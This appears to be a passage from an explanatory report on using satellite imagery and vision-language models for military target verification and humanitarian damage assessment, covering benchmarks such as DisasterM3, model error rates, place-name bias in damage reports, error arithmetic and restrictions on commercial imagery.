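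The duty falls on people, so a planner can't meet it by pointing to a model's output. If Maven recommended the school because a database called it an IRGC facility, the recommendation added no evidence about the building. To verify the target, someone had to check a source other than that label, such as a current image or a map. If a planner used a description from a vision-language model, they would need to know which image the model received and when a satellite took it, and a person would need to confirm the description's claims in that image. When no image can show what a building is used for, as with the long building at the airfield, the planner needs evidence from other sources.

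Better software may also make the duty more demanding. Searching public listings for thousands of addresses by hand might not be feasible before an urgent operation, but if a program can do it in minutes, a commander has much less excuse for skipping the search. Users who have seen a system's warning that the intelligence on a site is out of date also know that they still have something to verify. Article 57 also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

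Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that people to do it were already hard to find in 2017. A headquarters that lacks these people may rely most on software for judgements its staff are poorly equipped to check.

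## Damage assessment and humanitarian monitoring

Relief agencies, human rights groups and journalists use overhead images to find out what a disaster or a war has done to civilians. When floods cut the roads to a district or an army keeps visitors out, satellite images can be the only evidence from the first days. The images show physical changes, but analysts have to infer the cause.

| What the image shows | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
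|---|---|---|
| A missing roof, with rubble beyond the building's old outline | A destroyed building | Demolition or building work |
| Rows of new tents | A camp for displaced people | An army camp, or tents that stand empty |
| Blackened ground and walls without roofs | A burned village | An accidental fire |
| Freshly dug earth in rows | Graves | Trenches or drains |
| Water or debris across a road | A blocked road | Shallow water that trucks can cross |

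The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, and Sudan Witness concluded that an arson campaign between 2 and 16 May 2026 had burned the central market in Kauda, a town in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, according to allAfrica's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Splintering and Burning of Kauda* (2026). Satellite images can date such damage to the days between two pictures and show how far it spread. They rarely show who lit a fire or whether it was deliberate, so establishing either usually requires videos, witnesses or a pattern of fires that accidents would not explain.

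### How monitors check and word their findings

The United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) maps damage from floods, earthquakes and wars. Its maps usually carry a note that the analysis is preliminary and not yet validated in the field. The European Union's Copernicus service also makes rapid damage maps. According to *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), both the provider and an independent body check the quality of these maps.

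Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab (HRL) has monitored the war in Sudan since 2023. Its wording about El Fasher, a city in Darfur that the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured in October 2025, separates observation from inference. *Written Testimony* (2026), by HRL's director, Nathaniel Raymond, to a House of Commons committee, describes over 150 "piles consistent with clusters of human corpses". "Consistent with" means that corpses would explain what the images show, but the images alone don't prove it. HRL's estimate that 60,000 or more people may have died in the killings also draws on reports from people on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalists' work. Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026) reports that HRL's images showed almost no sign of civilians there a year after the city fell.

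In November 2026, HRL reported that Sudan's army had attacked vehicles and buildings in the city of El Nahud, including buildings in residential areas, and that many civilians were still there. HRL usually publishes detailed images with its findings, but this time it withheld the images of damage and the exact locations to protect civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't check the finding and have to rely on HRL's methods and past record.

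It is unclear whether UNOSAT or HRL uses vision-language models. Neither is known to have credited one with a published finding, though analysts could use one to sort images or draft text without saying so. UNOSAT has used a specialised model to map floods in radar images, but that model only marks water and does not describe the images.

### Grading damage step by step

To grade damage, an analyst or a program first lines up images from before and after the event, so that each building covers the same pixels in both. The next step is to outline every building on the earlier image, because a flattened house may have no clear outline in the later one. The last step is to grade each building and total the grades for the area.

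Researchers test software mainly on public collections of images that people have already graded for damage. One collection, xBD, has four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. Another, BRIGHT, has only intact, damaged and destroyed. Damaged buildings vary much more than intact ones. *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026) presents a system that compares buildings with written descriptions. For BRIGHT, the system needs nine descriptions of a damaged building but only three of an intact one.

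The area total also has to account for buildings that nobody could grade. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flooded area with 51 buildings, of which 27 have no damage, 7 have minor damage, 7 have major damage, 4 are destroyed and 6 have no grade. The flood damaged or destroyed 18 of the 45 graded buildings, or 40%. Counting the ungraded buildings as undamaged would lower the share to 35%, and counting them all as damaged would raise it to 47%. An honest report includes both the 18 of 45 figure and the number of ungraded buildings.

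### Walls and radar

An image from directly overhead shows roofs but not walls. An earthquake can crack every wall of a house or crush its ground floor while leaving the roof intact, so the house may be graded "no damage". Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* that assessments from overhead images tend to underestimate structural damage for reasons unrelated to AI.

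If the satellite views the scene at an angle, some walls become visible. The width of ground that a wall covers in the image is:

visible width = wall height × tan(angle from vertical)

In an image taken 15 degrees from the vertical, a wall 9 metres high covers the equivalent of 2.4 metres on the ground, which is eight pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel but only three at 80 centimetres. Walls facing away from the camera are hidden.

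Synthetic aperture radar helps detect building damage because it always views the ground from the side. A wall and the ground in front of it form a corner, which appears in the image as a bright line. If the wall collapses, the line usually fades or breaks up. Analysts can also compare the echoes from two passes over the same place, because rubble scatters the radar pulse differently from the building that stood there. But growing plants, parked trucks and construction can also change the echoes, and a cracked wall that is still standing may look the same as before.

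### How vision-language models do on disaster images

*DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind XLRS-Bench) introduced a test that several later studies have reused. The dataset has 26,988 images from 36 disasters and conflicts, at a ground sample distance of 0.8 metres, and 123,010 instruction-answer pairs. The tasks are based on the kinds of map that UNOSAT produces. The team tested 14 models, all now old. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly from optical images. The last column is for a small model after further training on DisasterM3.

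| Task | Guessing | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of disaster | 20 | 80 | 81 | 75 | 67 | 84 |
| Relations between damaged objects | 20 | 64 | 50 | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Number of damaged buildings | 20 | 26 | 24 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| Area of damaged road | 20 | 25 | 21 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

The models could usually tell a flood from a fire, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were barely better than guessing when they counted damaged buildings. Across all questions, GPT-4.1 scored 51% on landslides, 27% on earthquakes and 22% on armed conflict. Wang and colleagues explain that landslides mostly happen in rural places with few objects, whereas earthquakes often hit crowded cities.

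Training improved the small model's descriptions of disasters far more than its counting of damaged buildings. GPT-4.1's ratings of the descriptions for factual correctness rose from 1.9 to 4.4 out of 5, while counting accuracy went from 34.2% to 34.3%. Some of the gain in ratings may have come from learning the style of the reference texts, which GPT-4o had polished. The trained model would therefore give a relief worker a much more convincing report, but its count of damaged buildings would be no more reliable.

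All the tasks were harder when the later image was radar, and larger Qwen models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. The scoring may be partly responsible, because where people could not interpret part of a radar image, they took the correct answer from an optical image of the same place. A model could therefore lose marks for honestly answering that the radar image didn't show the damage.

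Tehrani and colleagues marked one building at a time in both images and asked models for its xBD grade. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 81% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 73% and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B 64%. Further training raised Qwen3-VL-8B to 89%. Some grades are much more common than others in this collection, so these figures don't show how many of the destroyed buildings a model would find.

The same problem is clearer when models identify a building's use. Qwen3-VL-30B was correct 91% of the time, but most of the buildings were homes. On a measure that gives every type of building equal weight, it scored 30%. Rescuers may need to find hospitals and fire stations first, but these are among the rare types. When counting all the buildings in a scene, models without extra training were off by 66 to 249 buildings on average.

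A model can also list a position and a damage grade for every building, which would let a reviewer check each one. *GeBDA* (2026) reports promising results from this approach with Google's open model Gemma, but warns that such models are prone to drift and hallucinate in long lists of coordinates.

### Newer models and specialised systems

*Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with specialised systems on DisasterM3 images from 15 disasters. The team's own system, SIREN, finds the buildings in the earlier image of each pair and uses small trained classifiers to determine whether each building is damaged, destroyed or residential. A short program then counts the buildings that meet the user's conditions. SatlasPretrain, the best of the rival specialised models on damaged buildings, predicts each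 count directly. The table shows the average error per pair of images.

| System | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Destroyed homes | Blocked road segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| SatlasPretrain | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.81 | 0.87 |
| Always answering zero | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

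The last row also gives the average number of such objects in a pair of images. Claude's count of damaged buildings was therefore off by about half that average. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on destroyed homes and blocked roads than a system that always answers zero, so it must have reported far too many in some images.

The comparison favours the specialised systems, which had trained on thousands of images from the same collection. Claude and GPT had no such training, and GPT ran with low reasoning effort. SIREN also beat the other specialised models on three disasters outside its training data, with an average error of 8.0 destroyed buildings per pair for the Eaton fire in California. Gupta and colleagues did not report results for Claude or GPT on these disasters, so SIREN's lead over them could be smaller on a new disaster.

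SIREN also lets a reviewer see which buildings it counted. It can still grade their damage wrongly, however, and specialised models can take shortcuts. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examines models that judge a building partly by its surroundings. Such a model might report the one intact house in a ruined street as destroyed.

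### How a place name changes the answer

People who ask a model about damage usually tell it where the image comes from. Chen and colleagues tested whether the stated location affects the answer. They showed 27 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, images from 43 disasters and changed only one sentence before the question. That sentence named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

| Place named | Damage reported where all buildings were intact | Damage reported where buildings were damaged |
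|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image, known for a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the request named the port. Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised the rate of false damage reports across all the models to 21.6%. On a set of intact areas, giving the models a "before" image tripled the effect of the place name, even though the image should have helped them recognize that nothing had changed.

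The effect was stronger for disasters that the models had more information about. In open models, it disappeared for recent disasters that they did not recognise. Tests of the internal workings of ten of these models found that they still held the visual information about damage, but the place name pushed the answer towards "yes". Models may therefore report too much damage at famous disaster sites and too little in villages that have never been in the news.

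Leaving out the place name is only a partial solution, because models also guess where an image was taken. Chen and colleagues tested models on 204 pictures of residential areas with no visible damage. When open models mistook a picture from a country without recent conflict for one from a conflict-affected country, they reported damage 19.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they mistook it for one from another peaceful country. For images of Khartoum, 45.7% of responses reported damage. False reports were more strongly associated with dry landscapes than with the guessed country, so the landscape may partly explain these results.

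Telling models to rely only on the image cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but it also lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. When the prompt gave the true share of damaged buildings, the effect was still 6.6 points.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model grades 1,000 buildings in a town, of which 100 are destroyed. It misses 20% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, so its list has 80 true reports and 45 false ones. The total of 125 looks close to 100, but 36% of the reports are false and 20 destroyed buildings are missing. If the model had made only 20 false reports, its total would have been exactly right, but a fifth of the list would still have been wrong. A test that scores only the total, as SIREN's did, doesn't detect errors that cancel out.

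A team that knows both error rates can correct the total:

true number = (number reported − false-report rate × all buildings) / (detection rate − false-report rate)

In this example, the formula gives (125 − 50) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 100. It doesn't show which reports are false, and the error rates may differ in the next disaster.

In a second town with 1,000 buildings and no damage, the model would report 50 destroyed buildings. An agency that divided its tents in proportion to the reports would send 29% of them to this undamaged town. Rescue teams could also go to the wrong place. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, models had to send one team to either an intact or a damaged site. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of a disaster's location than when it had the name of an ordinary place.

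Relief crews soon discover when a street reported as destroyed is intact, but an abuse that monitoring misses may never come to light. If a report wrongly lists no burned villages in a district, investigators may go elsewhere, and whoever burned the villages can cite the report in their defence. A false report of burning can lead people to accuse an army or militia of a crime it didn't commit, and it gives that group a reason to dismiss true reports from the same source.

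Courts need an even higher standard. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) distinguishes evidence, which documents what has happened, from operational intelligence, which helps one side decide what to do next. People who want to disprove evidence may have years to examine it. After the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, American aerial images of disturbed earth helped investigators find mass graves, and exhumations then established what was in them.

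A model's description could suggest where such an investigation should look, but it would be weak evidence on its own. A defence lawyer could ask which image the model received, whether the prompt named the place, and whether the model would repeat its answer. With 45 false reports on a list of 125, the lawyer would need to find only a few of the false ones to cast doubt on the 80 true ones. The original image file, with its date and source, and an analyst who can explain each finding are much harder to discredit.

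### Limits on commercial imagery

Outsiders can check a damage claim only if they can get an image of the place, and in 2026 getting one became harder in the Middle East. Journalists had used commercial satellite images to investigate the strike at Minab. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet then held back new images of the region for two weeks. In early April, Planet began withholding all images of the region indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor also limited who could use its images but denied that the government had asked it to.

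Planet restored access in July to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). But in November, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding images of the Middle East war at Washington's request.

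NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December that American officials and members of Congress fear Iran will use the images to target American bases. The allegations about MizarVision make this concern reasonable. But restrictions on the images also hide the damage that American strikes cause, and Villanueva warns that such restrictions can undermine journalism, humanitarian monitoring and the documentation of war crimes.

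Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in the Storybench article on these limits, reprinted by GIJN, that a delay in releasing images mainly makes investigators less certain in the short term. People may clear rubble or repair a roof within two weeks. If a satellite photographed the damage before then, investigators can still check a claim once the image is released, but a false claim may already have shaped decisions. Free Sentinel-2 images can show a large burned area, but at 10 metres per pixel a small house fills about one pixel. If a vision-language model wrongly describes a neighbourhood as intact, people outside government may have no image sharp enough to correct the error.

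### Where no analyst is available

A small relief group in a flooded district may have no way to get an answer except from a model. The results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that a strong model can be useful to such a group. Without training on the task, Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to the number of damaged buildings than an assumption of no damage would have. At the speeds measured, it would take about an hour and a half to answer eight questions about 100 square kilometres, while SIREN would take under two minutes. Services that rely on analysts deliver their maps within hours or days.

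A language model could make a system like SIREN easier to use, though few relief groups could build one. Gupta and colleagues describe an optional step in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns a plain-language question into a program for SIREN to run. The specialised classifiers would still judge the damage. The published tests used programs written directly, without this step, so they don't show how often Claude would misunderstand the question.

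Angelidis and colleagues reviewed 12 tests of AI agents (language models that plan a task and call other software) working with maps and satellite data. Only three tests included questions that had no answer, and none measured calibration. The reviewers conclude that the evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images and drafting maps for an analyst to edit. They propose replaying past emergencies with the images available at the time and comparing an agent's output with the maps that analysts delivered. Such a test would be especially useful to a group with no analyst, which would learn the agent's error rates before the next flood.

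A volunteer without special training can also do some of the checking. In the town with 1,000 buildings, comparing images of the 125 flagged buildings from before and after the event could remove many of the 45 false reports. A random sample of 100 unflagged buildings would contain about two damaged ones that the model had missed, giving a rough estimate of how many it missed overall. The volunteer could also ask the model each question with and without the place name and treat the case as undecided if the answer changed. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this rule left 16.5% of cases undecided.

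A humanitarian group can accept more errors for some uses than for others. A crew that drives to a flagged street and finds the houses intact loses some time but can correct the map. If the model flags a village as burned, the group should have an analyst examine the images before accusing anyone.
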